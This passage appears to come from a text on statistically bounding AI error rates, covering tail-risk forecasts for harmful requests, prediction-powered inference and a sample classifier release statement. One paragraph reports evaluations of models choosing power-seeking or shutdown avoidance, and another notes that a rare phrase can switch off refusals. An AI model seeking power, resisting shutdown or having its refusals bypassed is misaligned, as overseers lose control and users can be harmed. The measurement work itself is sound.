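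Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on Anthropic's models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If the 72% and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

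In a second experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the highest probability of a bad choice was 0.05. That is a good result, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it does when it is free to act.

A forecast of this kind has no δ. It is an extrapolation that has worked in some tests, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. The forecast assumes that the ten worst test requests already show the shape of the tail, an assumption a test-set bound does not need. If one request in 50,000 sets off a different mechanism, such as a phrase that switches off the model's refusals, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no such request. The forecast also assumes that requests in use come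 from the same distribution as the test. People who try to break a model on purpose will violate this assumption as soon as they learn what works. A test-set bound makes the same assumption but depends on it less, because a small change in the mix of requests can move the extreme tail much further than it moves an average. The longest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was about a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold.

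*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same idea to answer a slightly different question, namely how likely it is that at least one of n requests has a risk above some threshold τ. If F(τ) is the share of requests with a risk of at most τ, the answer is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one request in 1,000 is above the threshold, the chance of meeting at least one is 63% in 1,000 requests and more than 99.99% in 10,000. The paper estimates F from 30% of a set of 7,725 requests (309 requests in 25 paraphrases each) and compares the forecast with the other 70%. If paraphrases of one request ended up in both parts of this split, the test was easier than forecasting for new requests. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any threshold above the highest value in the sample, unless one assumes a shape for the tail.

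### Many model labels and a few human ones

When errors are common enough to count, the obstacle to estimating the error rate is usually the cost of labels. A second model can grade answers cheaply, but its mistakes bias the estimate. Lee and colleagues describe a correction that removes the bias but makes the estimate imprecise, because it divides by a number below 1. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the division.

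Draw N inputs at random and let the grader judge all of them. Draw another n at random and let both the grader and people judge those. Write g = 1 when the grader finds an error and y = 1 when people do. The estimate of the error rate is

(average of g over the N inputs) − (average of g − y over the n inputs).

The second average estimates the grader's bias, as in the monitoring method of Zhang, Cai and colleagues. The variance is Var(g)/N + Var(g − y)/n. The first term is close to zero when N is large, and the second is small if the grader and the people rarely disagree.

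Suppose the company's classifier has a true error of 2%, people label 2,000 live images, and a larger model grades 100,000. The grader catches 90% of the classifier's errors and wrongly marks 0.5% of its correct answers as errors. On average, it marks 2.29% of images as errors, and the correction subtracts 0.29 points. The standard error is 0.19 points, compared with 0.31 for the 2,000 human labels alone. Matching it without the grader would take about 3,300 more human labels.

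A poor grader increases the standard error. If it caught only 70% of errors and reported an error on 10% of correct answers, like the example grader of Lee and colleagues, the standard error would be 0.70 points, and the company would do better to ignore it. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1 chosen from the data. With the poor grader, the best weight is about 0.12 and the standard error returns to 0.30. With the good grader, the weight is 0.77 and the standard error falls slightly to 0.17.

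The human-labelled images must be a random sample from the same distribution as the rest, and they must not have been used to train or adjust the grader. The usual interval also relies on the normal approximation, which is doubtful when errors are rare. In the example, the 2,000 human labels would include only about four errors that the grader missed, and a sample with none would make the interval too narrow. When the company has to defend a low error rate, it is safer to apply exact binomial limits to the images the grader marked as errors and the images it passed, as with the flagged and cleared images in a monthly audit.

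### A release statement for the image classifier

Suppose the company received 40 million images for its classifier in October 2026, drew 10,000 of them at random and had three people label each one.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2 with 8-bit weights and a flag threshold of 0.62, as released |
| One error | An image that the model flags and most reviewers would clear, or the reverse |
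| Population | The 40 million images that users uploaded in October 2026 |
| Sample | 10,000 images drawn at random, none of them used in training or in choosing the model |
| Models tested on this sample | One |
| All images | 200 errors in 10,000 (2.0%), upper limit 2.25% |
| Images that deserved a flag | 100 missed of 300 (33.3%), upper limit 38.1% |
| Images that did not | 100 flagged of 9,700 (1.0%), upper limit 1.22% |
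| Method | Exact binomial limits, one-sided, 95% confidence for each |
| Date | 1 December 2026, valid until the model or threshold changes or the next monthly audit replaces it |

The company tested the 8-bit version because that is the one it runs. It drew the sample at random from all uploads, so few of the images come from the same burst of near-identical frames. Even if every upload came in a burst of ten, a sample of 10,000 from 40 million would include only about 11 pairs from the same burst, so the images can be treated as independent. If the company had taken 1,000 complete bursts instead, it would have to widen the limits.

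Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so all three are guaranteed to hold together with only 85% confidence. Splitting δ three ways raises the limits to 2.32%, 39.5% and 1.27%, and gives 95% confidence in all three together. The row for images that deserved a flag matters more than these small changes, because a buyer who saw only the 2.25% would not learn that the classifier misses about a third of those images.

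The company could write: "Version 4.2 disagreed with the majority of three reviewers on 200 of 10,000 images drawn at random from all October 2026 uploads, so with 95% confidence its error rate on those uploads was at most 2.25%. It missed 100 of the 300 images it should have flagged."
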